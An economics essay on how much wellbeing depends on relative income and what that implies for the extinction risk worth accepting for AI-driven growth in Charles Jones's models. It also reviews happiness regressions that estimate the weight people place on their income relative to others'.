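# How strongly wellbeing depends on relative income, and what that implies for the catastrophe risk worth accepting for AI-driven growth

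## Models that weigh AI-driven growth against extinction risk

Relative income is a person's income compared with the incomes of others, such as neighbours, colleagues, or the country as a whole. When one person gets a raise, they can buy more and they move up relative to everyone else. When all incomes rise at the same rate, people can buy more but their relative positions don't change. So if people value their standing as well as what they can buy, general growth makes each of them better off by less than an individual raise of the same size would.

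Economists have debated the size of this effect for decades, mostly with taxes and happiness in mind. More recently, it has also become relevant to deciding whether to adopt advanced AI. AI may speed up growth enormously by taking over much of the work of invention. It may also cause human extinction if people build systems more capable than themselves and lose control of them. A few economists have modeled both possibilities together to calculate the risk cutoff, the highest probability of extinction at which adopting the technology would still be worth it. Any such calculation needs an estimate of how much better off people become when everybody's income rises.

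The two models used here come from *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) by Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford. The journal version appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024. Jones offers the models as a way to see which economic forces matter, and warns that an exact answer would need parameters nobody can estimate precisely.

### Utility and its curvature

Economists use a utility function to turn a person's yearly consumption (roughly, spending on goods and services) into a number for how well off that person is. The number rises with consumption, but by less and less as the person gets richer. The curvature of utility, written γ (gamma), controls how fast the gains shrink. If consumption doubles, one more dollar is worth half as much when γ is 1, a quarter as much when γ is 2, and an eighth as much when γ is 3.

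Jones uses a form that is standard in macroeconomics:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) when γ is not 1, and u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

Here c is consumption and ū is a constant. With γ = 1, the logarithmic case, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility has no upper limit. With γ above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before and utility can never exceed ū, so even infinite consumption would bring only a finite gain.

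The constant ū does not matter for most purposes. Someone choosing between two investments compares one level of consumption with another, and the constant cancels out. It matters for extinction risk because the comparison is then between being alive and being dead. Jones sets the utility of being dead to zero. This is a convention, but given it, the utility of living must be positive for anyone to prefer staying alive, and the size of ū determines how much a living person has to lose. Philip Trammell, an economist who works on growth and existential risk, similarly argues in *Utility Growth and the VSL* that people's financial risk-taking reveals only the curvature of utility, so finding its level requires evidence from choices that involve a risk of death.

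### What a year of life is worth

People often make such choices, as when they pay for safer cars or ask for higher wages to do dangerous work. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* explains how to turn these payments into a single figure. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call the $10 million the value of a statistical life. It does not measure what anyone would pay to escape certain death.

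Jones takes $10 million as the value for a 40-year-old American who might live another 40 years, which comes to $250,000 for each year of life. He puts consumption per person at around $40,000. A year of life is therefore worth about six years of consumption. In the notation of the model this ratio is

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c),

where u′(c) is the extra utility from one more dollar. The top of the fraction is everything a person gets from a year of being alive. Dividing by u′(c) converts it into dollars, and dividing by c expresses the dollars as years of consumption.

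The figure of six then determines ū. With today's average US consumption set to 1, ū must be 6 when γ = 1, 7 when γ = 2, and 6.5 when γ = 3. When γ = 2, the average American has a utility of 6 today, and no amount of money could raise it above 7. Unlimited wealth would therefore add one sixth of the utility that person already gets from being alive.

Jones's estimate that a year of life is worth about six years of consumption still looks reasonable with newer figures. His later paper, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), puts US consumption per person in 2023 at around $56,000. With the same $10 million value of a statistical life, a year of life would be worth only about 4.5 years of consumption. But the official value has also risen. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021)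 gives $13.2 million for 2023 and $14.2 million for 2025. Dividing the 2023 value by 40 years and by $56,000 gives 5.9.

The ratio v also rises as people get richer. If consumption doubles, v rises from 6 to about 6.7 with logarithmic utility, and to 13 with γ = 2. Richer people have more to lose by dying and gain less from extra money, so they should be warier of deadly gambles, and this wariness grows faster when utility is more curved. Jones infers that people in poor countries, and poor people in rich ones, would have reason to accept more risk from AI than the well-off.

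### How long to run the AI

In the first model, a society decides how many years to run a powerful AI system. While the AI runs, consumption grows by g = 10% a year, a deliberately generous assumption given that US growth has averaged about 2% a year for a century and a half. Each year of running it also carries a probability δ of ending the human race. Jones tries 1% and 2%, and describes both as "completely made up". To keep the mathematics simple, he assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. Society faces the combined risk of the years it chose, and if it survives, people consume at the higher level forever.

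Consider the decision to add one more year. The cost is a probability δ of losing everything, and since a year of life is worth v years of consumption, the expected loss is δ × v. The gain is a rise of g in consumption. Both apply to the same people over the same future, so population size and the discount rate cancel out. Running the AI for longer is worthwhile as long as δ × v is less than g, and the best moment to stop comes when

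v(c) = g / δ.

With annual growth (g) of 10% and an annual extinction risk (δ) of 1%, g/δ is 10. Today a year of life is worth six years of consumption (v = 6), which is below 10, so the AI should start running. It should stop once people are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

With logarithmic utility, that requires the logarithm of consumption to rise by 4, which means a 55-fold increase in consumption. This takes 40 years at 10% growth a year. For comparison, US income per head only doubled in the past 40 years, according to *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article on Jones's work from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. At an extinction risk of 1% a year, a society with these preferences would accept a 33% probability of extinction over the 40 years.

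With γ = 2, v rises from 6 to 10 after consumption has grown by only 57%. The AI runs for 4.5 years and the total risk is 4%. With γ = 3, it runs for 2.4 years and the total risk is about 2%.

The answer is just as sensitive to δ, the extinction risk. If δ is 2% a year instead of the 1% that Jones invented, g/δ falls to 5, which is below 6, and the best choice is never to switch the AI on. This holds for every value of γ in the comparison, including the logarithmic case, where the best choice at 1% is to run the AI for 40 years.

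This set-up assumes that growth stops when the AI does, which makes the AI look better than it should. Tom Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* for non-economists instead lets the economy grow at 2% a year without AI, and it spreads the risk over time. In the case where the change matters most, the best length of time to run the AI drops from 37 years to 15. In another case, the planner no longer uses the AI at all. The effect is modest in the other cases.

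### A single gamble

Jones's second model is closer to how people usually talk about the problem, and it is the one that gives a risk cutoff. Society makes a single decision about whether to adopt the AI. Adoption kills everyone at once with probability δ and otherwise makes consumption grow faster forever.

Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 100 years. Jones also discounts the future at 1% a year, after allowing for births. Deaths and discounting together mean that the weight on each later year shrinks by 2% a year. Welfare, U, is the sum of everybody's utility over all future years with these weights. Adopting the AI is worthwhile if (1 − δ) × U(with AI) is greater than U(without AI), and so the cutoff is

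δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI).

When γ = 2, utility in any year is 7 minus 1/c. With weights shrinking at 2% a year, the constant 7 adds up to 350. The shortfall 1/c, which fades as people grow richer, is subtracted from that. With ordinary growth the shortfall adds up to 25, so total welfare is 325. With 10% growth it adds up to about 8, so total welfare is about 342. The ratio of the first total to the second is 0.951, so the cutoff for acceptable risk is 4.9%. If AI made consumption infinite on the first day, the shortfall would vanish, welfare would be 350, and the cutoff would be 7.1%, about two percentage points higher than with 10% growth.

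Jones reports these cutoffs:

| Curvature γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The 93% in the first row also reflects the ceiling on utility. At γ = 1.01, the ceiling is 106, nearly 18 times the present level of 6. At exactly γ = 1, utility has no ceiling, so any risk short of certain extinction would be worth accepting for infinite consumption. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and notes that a large literature in economics uses values of γ above 1.

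In the last column, AI also cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year. The cutoffs jump because the gains from longer life are not subject to the diminishing marginal utility of consumption. Future utility is now discounted at 1.5% a year instead of 2%, which makes the same stream of utility worth a third more, and that alone would justify a 25% risk. Jones describes mortality and extinction as being "in the same units". Relative income matters for the first two columns, but it has no obvious bearing on this part of the gain, since a longer life is worth having even when the neighbours live longer too.

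Jones's 2025 paper cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The cutoff at γ = 2 is 4.9%, just below the lower estimate, so modest corrections to the model could change the decision. For instance, using 4.5 for the value of a year of life raises the cutoff to a little over 6%.

Giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth. When Jones cuts the net discount rate from 1% to −0.45%, the cutoff for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each individual's odds are the same. Many people think extinction is much worse than that, which would lower the cutoffs if they are right. On the other side, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025)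 object in *Existential Risk and Growth* that models of this kind assume stagnation carries no risk. If dangerous technologies already exist, faster growth may bring the means to control them sooner.

### What later models keep

Later work has changed the scenarios much more than the utility function. Jones's 2025 paper on how much to spend on AI safety uses the same function with a curvature of 2. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add AI systems that turn against human interests only after years of good behaviour, and dangers that build up as the economy grows. They also use a function of this family and set the utility of death to zero, but they fix the constant by giving zero utility to consumption at bare subsistence. Their tolerated risks are far more extreme. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the tolerated risk of immediate extinction is 45% at γ = 1,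 0.28% at γ = 1.5, and about 0.001% at γ = 2.

The constant explains most of this. Those figures imply that today's consumption is around 47,000 times the subsistence level. At γ = 1.5, a year of life would then be worth more than 400 years of consumption, whereas Americans' choices about risk imply about six years. Jones's calibration is therefore the better starting point.

In all of these calculations, a person's utility depends only on their own consumption. Jones writes that the people in his model "each benefit from the higher growth". If AI makes everyone 55 times richer, each person gains the same amount as if they alone had become 55 times richer.

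The figure of six is based on the EPA's estimate of the value of a statistical life. That estimate goes back to a review of 26 studies, 21 of which looked at the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. A worker who accepts such a job earns more while other people's wages stay the same, so the extra money may buy a better relative position as well as more goods. AI-driven growth would supply more goods but not a better relative position. The relative-income weight, α (alpha), measures this difference as the share of the private benefit of extra income that disappears when all incomes rise in the same proportion. The models don't allow for the difference, so Jones, like Growiec and Prettner, in effect sets α to zero.

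## Writing concern for relative income into the utility function

Suppose prices stay the same and a worker gains only 60% as much wellbeing from a 10% raise for everyone as from a 10% raise for her alone. The other 40% of the benefit is lost because everyone else's income rose too, so her α is 0.4. She would value the general raise about as much as a 6% raise for herself alone. If α were 0, she would gain equally from either 10% raise, and if α were 1, general growth would not make her better off, even if it let her buy more.

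Johansson-Stenman and Sterner (2013), in *Discounting and Relative Consumption*, call the same quantity the degree of positionality. They define it for the last dollar a person spends, as the share of that dollar's benefit that comes from improved relative consumption. When everyone starts out equal, this works out as

α = −(∂u/∂C) / (∂u/∂c).

Here c is the person's own consumption and C is reference consumption, the average consumption of the people she compares herself with. The numerator is the harm she suffers when others spend a dollar more, and the denominator is her benefit from spending a dollar more herself.

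### Three utility functions

Economists have several ways of putting α into a utility function. They give similar answers for small changes in income but very different ones for the enormous increases that AI might bring.

In form A, people get utility from c divided by C^α, instead of from c alone:

u = ū + (c/C^α)^(1−γ)/(1−γ) when γ is not 1, and u = ū + log c − α log C when γ = 1.

If α is 0.5 and everyone else's consumption quadruples, C^α doubles, so a person must double her own consumption to stay as well off. Macroeconomists usually model comparisons this way. Turri (2026), in *Human, All Too Human Growth*, traces the approach to work from the early 1990s, much of it on asset prices.

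Form B adds up two separate sources of utility, with a weight of 1−α on absolute consumption and α on relative consumption:

u = ū + (1−α) × c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) + α log(c/C).

When γ = 1, log c replaces the fraction in the middle. Someone who consumes as much as her reference group has a relative consumption of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so comparison doesn't change her utility.

AI-driven growth, in Jones's models, raises everyone's consumption together, so c and C stay equal. With γ = 1, both functions then reduce to the same expression:

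u = ū + (1−α) log c.

Each doubling of everyone's consumption still adds a constant amount of utility, but only 1−α times as much as it would if people did not care about relative income.

With γ above 1, the two functions part ways. In form A, c/C^α becomes c^(1−α) when c and C are equal. Turri shows that the economy then grows just as it would if people ignored each other and their utility had a curvature of

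α + (1−α)γ.

This is a weighted average of 1 and γ, so when γ is above 1 it is lower than γ. For example, with α = 0.5, a γ of 2 becomes 1.5 and a γ of 3 becomes 2. Concern for relative income makes the first gains from growth smaller and leaves the ceiling on utility unchanged, but people take longer to reach the flat part of the utility curve. This is because c^(1−α) grows more slowly than consumption. If everyone's consumption quadruples and α is 0.5, it only doubles. With γ = 2, each further dollar for everyone then adds more utility than it would if α were 0.

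Johansson-Stenman and Sterner reached a similar result when studying how heavily governments should discount the distant future in climate policy. They found that, under fairly mild conditions, curvature is lower for a whole generation than for one person. In one of their examples, people care about the difference between their own consumption and half of everyone else's, and an individual curvature of 2 corresponds to a social curvature of 1.

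Form B instead leaves the curvature at γ and multiplies every gain from general growth, including the gain from unlimited wealth, by 1−α.

The choice between the two forms matters less than it seems, because much depends on where the value of γ comes from. Estimates based on how individuals gamble with their own money give γ, since the neighbours' consumption stays the same whether the gamble pays off or not. Estimates based on how fast a whole economy's consumption grows at a given interest rate give α + (1−α)γ, which already includes the effect of comparison. Jones takes his values from a macroeconomic literature, so his curvature of 2 may already include it too. In that case the 2 should not be lowered again to account for comparison, and form A gives the same utility from general growth as form B with γ = 2.

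Turri's own proposal, form C, starts from the idea that comparison matters more as people grow richer. He gives two reasons for this. Status may be a luxury that people attend to once they have met their basic needs, as Veblen and Maslow thought. Or high standing may simply be scarce, as Hirsch and Frank argued, because growth supplies more goods but can't supply more places at the top. Form C makes utility depend on a blend of absolute and relative consumption:

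x = [(1−α) × c^((η−1)/η) + α × (c/C)^((η−1)/η)]^(η/(η−1)).

This x replaces c in the ordinary utility function. The new parameter η (eta) measures how easily absolute consumption can make up for a lack of relative consumption. When η = 1, form C becomes form A. When η is below 1, having a lot of one does little for people who are short of the other.

If η = ½, for example, general growth gives x = 1/[(1−α)/c + α]. As consumption rises, (1−α)/c shrinks towards zero and x approaches 1/α. If α is 0.5, x can never exceed 2. Utility therefore has a ceiling even when γ = 1 and utility is the logarithm of x. In Jones's calibration today's utility is 6, and with α = 0.5 the most it could reach is 6.69. His finding that logarithmic utility justifies any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption no longer holds.

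The table gives the gain in utility when everyone's consumption rises equally, with today's utility at 6, α = 0.5 and η = ½.

| Curvature and growth | Only absolute consumption matters | Form A | Form B | Form C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1, consumption doubles | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| γ = 1, consumption rises tenfold | 2.30 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0.60 |
| γ = 1, unlimited consumption | no limit | no limit | no limit | 0.69 |
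| γ = 2, consumption doubles | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| γ = 2, consumption rises tenfold | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| γ = 2, unlimited consumption | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In form C, α is the share of the private benefit that disappears at today's level of consumption. The share that disappears grows as consumption rises. With the values in the table, it goes from 50% today to 67% after consumption doubles and 91% after consumption rises tenfold. The share also grows in form B when γ is above 1, because the value of absolute consumption falls faster than the value of relative consumption. With γ = 2, it also reaches 91% after a tenfold rise, which is why the last two columns match. The share stays constant only in form A.

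Johansson-Stenman and Sterner think the findings suggest that comparison matters more to richer people, but they call them inconclusive and mention theoretical work in which the poor can be especially concerned with status. Turri's paper is purely theoretical and contains no estimate of η. Form C is therefore best treated as a test of how much could go wrong if α measured today doesn't hold at much higher incomes.

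### Why people's own choices rarely reveal α

Economists usually infer what people value from what they choose. This works badly for α, because no one person can noticeably change C, the average consumption of everyone else. In form A with γ = 1, each person takes the term −α log C as fixed, so someone with an α of 0.9 would choose the same job, savings and investments as someone with an α of 0.

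The situation is different for a social planner, the imaginary decision-maker in economic models who counts the effects on everyone, because raising consumption for all also raises C. Turri shows that in form A the extra utility from one more dollar is then 1−α times what an individual expects from a dollar of her own. But an economy run by such a planner would grow at the same rate as one in which everyone ignores their effect on others, because the factor 1−α is the same at every level of consumption and so cancels out of any choice between consuming now and later. If form A is correct, α can't be inferred even from a country's savings and growth rates.

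People's choices about risks to their lives can be misleading. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Relative Position*, Frank and Sunstein (2001) imagine two workers, Smith and Jones. Each can take a safe job at $300 a week or a risky one at $350. Each values safety at $100 a week, gets the equivalent of $100 from earning more than the other, and loses the equivalent of $100 from earning less.

If both take the safe job, each gets $300 in pay and safety he values at $100, for a total of $400. If Smith then switches to the risky job, his total rises to $450 and Jones's falls to $300. Jones has the same incentive to switch, and if he has already done so, Smith gets $350 by following him instead of $300 by staying. So both end up in risky jobs with $350 each, although both would have preferred $400. An economist who saw them turn down safety for an extra $50 a week would conclude that they value safety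 at less than $50, when they actually value it at $100.

### The value of a year of life to a planner

Jones's figure for the value of a year of life, six years of consumption, rests largely on choices of this kind. In his formula, v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c) · c), the u′(c) at the bottom of the fraction is the extra utility from a dollar that only one person receives. A planner deciding whether to speed up growth for everybody needs the extra utility from a dollar that everyone receives, which is 1−α times as large. Today's value of a year of life is therefore

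6/(1−α)

years of consumption. With α at 0.3 this comes to 8.6 years, and with α at 0.5 it comes to 12. People aren't any more attached to life than before. The general rise in consumption that they would get in exchange is worth less to them.

When γ = 1, the planner's value at a later consumption level c is 6/(1−α) + log c. It rises as in Jones's model, but from a higher starting point. With an α of 0.4, it is already 10 today, the level at which the society in his first model switches off an AI that carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. When γ is above 1, the starting point is the same, but its later path depends on the form of the utility function.

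The same correction appears in research on public goods. Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman (2013), in *State-Variable Public Goods and Social Comparisons over Time*, consider shared goods that build up or run down over the years, with the global climate as their main example. In the simplest version of their model, a government that adds up what individuals would pay for such a good should multiply the total by 1/(1−α). Someone who pays alone falls behind her neighbours, so she is willing to pay less than she would if everyone paid through taxes. The multiplier disappears if people are asked how much they would pay if everybody else had to pay the same. Workers who accept danger money decide individually, so the multiplier applies to most of the evidence behind the figure of six.

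Frank and Sunstein propose a smaller correction, based on a Dutch estimate that a family needs about a 3.3% rise in income to make up for a 10% rise in everyone else's, which means an α of one third. They calculate that a worker who would pay $1,000 a year for extra safety on her own would pay about $333 more if others paid too. That would raise a $5 million value of a statistical life to about $6.7 million. But their calculation is incomplete, because if everyone pays the additional $333, nobody falls behind on that payment either, so each person would pay another third of it, and so on. The payments add up to $1,500, which is the original $1,000 divided by 1−α.

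They also give a reason for a smaller correction. Employees of the same firm usually share the same level of safety, so a worker who moves to a safer, lower-paying firm doesn't fall behind her new colleagues. If she compares herself only with colleagues, her choice reflects the full value of safety and needs no correction. If colleagues make up half of her reference group and α is one third, the planner's figure is 7.5 years of consumption instead of 9. The formula 6/(1−α) is therefore an upper estimate.

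Kniesner and Viscusi (2002), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a reply to Frank and Sunstein, reject the whole argument because they see no reason to believe that relative position matters much for personal decisions or for the official value of safety. In *Value of a Statistical Life*, they later tested the idea with American data by adding each worker's rank in the state's wage distribution to the equations economists use to estimate danger pay. The estimated value of a statistical life fell by 25–33%, whereas the positional argument predicts a rise. If this were the right correction, Jones's 6 would become 4 to 4.5.

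This test has a weakness because a worker's rank depends on her wage, so holding rank constant removes part of the wage difference that danger pay creates. That would tend to lower the estimate even if nobody cared about rank. The result also doesn't bear directly on the size of α, since α concerns what happens when all wages change together.

The correction also assumes that comparison reduces the benefit of extra income but not the value of being alive. Utility today stays at 6 whatever the value of α, and only the gains from further growth shrink. If people valued safety mainly for being safer than others, the numerator would shrink along with the denominator. If safety were as positional as income, 1−α would cancel and the value would return to 6. Frank and Sunstein accept that relative safety may matter a little, since a risk seems less objectionable where everyone runs it, but they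 think it matters less than relative income, partly because people can't easily see how safe others are. The assumption seems more secure for extinction than for dangerous jobs, since extinction leaves nobody to compare oneself with.

### Three ways to estimate α

Ordinary choices reveal little about α, so researchers estimate it from situations where reference income varies separately from a person's own income, or where people can choose both.

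The most common method uses surveys that ask people how satisfied or happy they are. Researchers fit an equation such as

wellbeing = a + b log(own income) + d log(reference income),

usually with age, health, employment and other circumstances included as well. If comparison hurts, d is negative. When a person's own income rises by a given percentage, wellbeing rises in proportion to b. When everyone's income rises by the same percentage, it rises in proportion to b + d. The share of the benefit that has disappeared is

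α = −d/b.

With a coefficient of 0.5 on own income and −0.2 on reference income, α is 0.4. Frank and Sunstein describe the same number as the percentage by which a person's income must rise to make up for a 1% rise in the incomes of the people she compares herself with. The estimate depends on the researcher's guess about who those people are. If people compare themselves with old schoolmates but the data contain the incomes of neighbours, the estimate may miss most of the effect.

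Choice experiments avoid this problem by telling people what everyone else earns. Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2001), in *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?*, give an example with two imaginary societies that differ only in income. In society 1, a person earns $2,500 a month and the average is $3,000. In society 2, the person earns $2,040 and the average is $2,000. Someone who finds them equally attractive must get the same value of c/C^α from each, so

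α = log(2,500/2,040) / log(3,000/2,000) = 0.5.

A person who prefers society 1, where she has more money but less than most, has an α below 0.5, while one who prefers society 2 has an α above 0.5. Researchers can narrow the range by repeating the question with different incomes. The curvature γ doesn't affect the answer, because it doesn't change which of two values of c/C^α is larger. The result changes slightly if people care about the difference between their own income and a fraction of the average, instead of the ratio. Someone indifferent between the two societies then has a fraction of 0.46, rather than an α of 0.5.

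These experiments can reveal α because respondents choose C along with c, as a planner would. The drawback is that the choices are hypothetical.

A third method compares two wellbeing gradients for the same country. People who live there at the same time have roughly the same national average as a reference, so the difference in wellbeing between richer and poorer residents reflects the full private benefit of income. National growth raises the average as well, so only 1−α of that benefit should remain. Therefore

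α = 1 − (gradient for national growth) / (gradient within the country).

If people with 10% more income than their compatriots report 0.05 points more wellbeing, and 10% national growth raises average wellbeing by 0.03 points, α is 0.4. The economist Richard Easterlin found that richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, yet average happiness stays roughly constant as countries grow richer. If both findings are right, the gradient for national growth is zero and α is 1.

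This method assumes that people compare themselves with the whole country. If rich people compare themselves mostly with other rich people, the gradient within the country leaves out some of the private benefit of income, and the formula underestimates α. The method also assumes that income is what makes richer residents happier. If part of the gap comes from better health, or from happy people earning more, the gradient is too steep and the formula overestimates α.

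Any estimate based on reported wellbeing may also be distorted by rescaling, where people change how they use the scale as their circumstances change, so that the same answer stands for a different level of wellbeing. Alpizar and colleagues describe an argument by Brekke and by Osmani that people judge their happiness against a norm, which may rise with income. Someone who answers "very happy" in a rich society would then be happier than someone who gives the same answer in a poor one. Average answers could stay flat for decades while people's lives improved, and the comparison of national gradients would put α too high. Regressions would also put α too high if people with rich neighbours became stricter judges of their own lives without feeling any worse. Choice experiments avoid this problem because respondents choose between societies instead of rating their happiness.

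## Happiness regressions that include other people's income

The most common way to estimate α is to regress survey measures of wellbeing on people's own income and the income of a reference group. Some of the best-known studies find that the two effects are about equal and opposite, which puts α at 1. But these regressions are compatible with a wide range of values, and a single dataset can give an α of 0.5 or 3.5 depending on whose incomes are used as the reference.

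### British workers and their jobs

*Satisfaction and Comparison Income* (Clark and Oswald, 1995), published in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 1996, is an early and influential example. It used a late-1991 survey of 5,195 British employees, who rated their satisfaction with their jobs from 1 (not satisfied at all) to 7 (completely satisfied). Nearly a third chose 7.

The survey didn't ask people whom they compared themselves with, so Clark and Oswald estimated what a typical worker of the same age, sex, education, occupation, industry and region would earn. They used this predicted pay as the reference income. They then related job satisfaction to the logarithms of own pay and predicted pay, along with hours, age, sex, health and broad type of work.

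Own pay got a coefficient of 0.11 and predicted pay one of −0.20. The ratio gives

α = 0.20 / 0.11 = 1.8.

Taken literally, the estimates imply that a 10% raise for everyone would make British workers less satisfied with their jobs, which Clark and Oswald themselves call counter-intuitive. But a statistical test could not reject the hypothesis that the effects of a worker's own income and other people's income were equal and opposite, which would mean an α of 1.

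That was only one of four versions of the regression that include a reference income:

| Satisfaction with | Reference income | Own-income coefficient | Reference coefficient | Implied α | Equal and opposite? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Predicted pay | 0.11 | −0.20 | 1.8 | Not rejected |
| Job, different controls | Predicted pay | 0.12 | −0.26 | 2.2 | Rejected |
| Job | Official average pay by sex and weekly hours | −0.001 | −0.26 | Undefined | Rejected |
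| Pay | Predicted pay | 0.77 | −0.31 | 0.4 | Rejected |

The estimates of α above 1 come from dividing by a small, uncertain number. In the first row, the margin of error on the own-pay coefficient runs from about 0.01 to 0.21, so α could be anything from about 1 to 17 even if the −0.20 were exactly right.

Another problem with the third row is that the equation already controls for sex and hours, so the official average adds little beyond the nonlinear relationship between pay and hours. If satisfaction is also nonlinear in hours, the reference coefficient will also reflect that nonlinearity.

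The estimate of α also depends on which kind of satisfaction is measured. Most of the benefits of higher pay come outside work, so a raise may improve people's lives without much changing how they rate their jobs. This would make the own-pay coefficient small and α large. When the question is about satisfaction with pay, the own-pay coefficient is far bigger and α falls to 0.4. But satisfaction with pay is also a narrow measure, and the utility in Jones's models covers the whole of life.

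### German panel data on life satisfaction

Ferrer-i-Carbonell (2002), in *Income and Well-being*, used a German survey that interviews the same people every year. Her data covered about 16,000 people between 1992 and 1997, who rated their happiness with life as a whole from 0 to 10, with an average of 6.9. She sorted them into 50 groups by education (five levels), age (five bands) and residence in East or West Germany, and took each group's average family income as the reference income. Because she had several answers from each person, she could allow for some lasting differences in temperament, such as optimism.

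The coefficients on own and reference income were very similar in size and opposite in sign. The reference coefficient was slightly larger in West Germany and slightly smaller in East Germany and in the whole sample. She concluded that wellbeing stays fairly constant when everyone in a group gets the same rise in income, so α is about 1.

A worked example in the same paper implies a much lower α, about 0.55. A person has a family income of about 3,500 marks a month, in a group that averages 3,800. If the family's income rises to 15,000 marks, the person's satisfaction on the model's underlying scale rises from 3.740 to 4.106. If the group's average then rises to 15,000 as well, satisfaction falls to 3.916, so nearly half of the gain remains.

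The example uses a version of the equation that replaces reference income with the gap between own and reference income. In principle, the two versions contain the same information and should give much the same α. They don't, which suggests that the effects of own and reference income are hard to separate even with 16,000 people.

Ferrer-i-Carbonell also found that West Germans below their group's average income were less satisfied the further below it they were, while being further above the average had no detectable effect on satisfaction. If comparisons work this way, α varies from person to person. Someone below the average benefits more from a raise of her own than from a general raise, because only her own raise narrows the gap. For someone above the average, the gap has no effect, so both kinds of raise are worth the same and α is 0.

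### The argument for an α near 1

Clark, Frijters and Shields (2008), in *Relative Income, Happiness, and Utility*, surveyed this literature to explain Easterlin's findings. They write wellbeing as

wellbeing = m × log(own income) + n × log(own income / reference income),

plus the effects of other circumstances. This is form A with γ = 1, multiplied by a constant. A regression on own and reference income gives m + n as the coefficient on own income and −n as the coefficient on reference income, so

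α = n / (m + n).

If the coefficients are equal and opposite, m is zero, and extra income makes people happier only by raising their income relative to others'. The survey describes Clark and Oswald's result this way and cites a Canadian study of neighbourhoods with the same pattern. Boyce and Brown (2008) also call equal and opposite coefficients the typical finding in *Income Rank and Upward Comparisons*.

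Often the only evidence that own income and other people's income have equal and opposite effects is that researchers could not reject the hypothesis. Boyce and Brown followed British adults over several years, and in their own regression the coefficient was 0.044 on own income and 0.009 on the region's average income. A comparison effect would make the regional coefficient negative. They could not reject equal and opposite effects (α = 1), but the standard error on the regional coefficient was about 0.11, more than twice the own-income coefficient. They therefore could not have rejected the absence of a comparison effect (α = 0) either, or one three times the size of the own-income effect (α = 3).

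Clark and colleagues themselves set α, the weight on relative income, at two thirds. They took this figure from a study of 9,200 households in China by John Knight and Lina Song, who found that relative income was at least twice as important for happiness as actual income. Knight and Song had the advantage of asking people whom they compared themselves with, and 68% named others in their own village. But they also relied on people's own impressions of whether they earned more or less than the village average. Contented people may rate their position more generously, which would raise the estimate of α.

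The survey then combines the two thirds with evidence that about 60% of the benefit of a raise fades within two years as people get used to it, which leaves only 13% of the original benefit. The α in this calculation is still 0.67, not 0.87, because adaptation reduces the value of a personal raise as well as a general one. Adaptation is a separate reason to expect less from growth.

### Errors in own income

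Survey respondents misremember their income or leave parts of it out. Even an accurate figure is only a rough guide to what they can spend, since they may be saving or living off savings. This noise weakens the estimated link between own income and satisfaction. It affects reference income less, because errors tend to cancel out in an average. Since the own-income coefficient is the denominator of α, the noise would seem to make α too high. Clark and Oswald mention it as a possible reason why their regressions imply that raising everyone's income lowers satisfaction.

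Noise in measured own income can make the estimated α too high. Suppose the true coefficients are 0.5 on own income and −0.25 on reference income, so that α is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, and noise reduces the first coefficient by 30%, to 0.35. If reference income adds no information about what a person really earns, its coefficient stays at −0.25 and the estimated α is 0.25/0.35 ≈ 0.71.

Usually it does give a clue. If people of a woman's age and education earn a lot, she probably does too, even if she reported less. The regression then gives reference income some of the credit that belongs to own income. If the group average is the best available predictor of her income, the reference coefficient goes from −0.25 to −0.10, and the estimated α is only 0.29. The general formula in this case is

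estimated α = 1 − (1 − true α) / λ,

where λ is the share of the own-income coefficient that survives the noise. A true α of 1 gives an estimate of 1 however large the errors are, and a true α below 1 gives an estimate that is lower still.

Clark and Oswald's predicted pay and Ferrer-i-Carbonell's group averages are close to this second case because both come from survey respondents' incomes. Errors in own income are therefore a poor reason to dismiss their high values of α, but a better reason to doubt estimates that use an outside measure of reference income only loosely related to each person's earnings.

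Boyce and Brown tried to correct for problems with the income variable by using whether the interviewer had seen a payslip to predict a person's place in the income distribution. This nearly tripled the estimated effect of that place on life satisfaction. If Clark and Oswald's own-pay coefficient were also three times too small, and the reference coefficient were correct, their α of 1.8 would fall to 0.6. But people who can show a payslip have regular jobs and may differ in other ways that affect satisfaction, so the tripling is doubtful.

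The own-income coefficient may also be too high, because happy and healthy people may earn more. When Boyce and Brown compared each person only with themselves in other years, the coefficient dropped from 0.131 to 0.044.

### Choosing the comparison group

Boyce, Brown and Moore (2010), in *Money and Happiness*, used 86,679 answers about life satisfaction from the same British survey between 1997 and 2004. They tried three comparison groups: people in the same region, people of the same sex and level of education, and people of a similar age. The coefficient on own income was about 0.10 with each group. The coefficient on reference income was −0.05 for region, −0.21 for sex and education, and −0.37 for age. The implied values of α are 0.5, 2.1 and 3.5, respectively.

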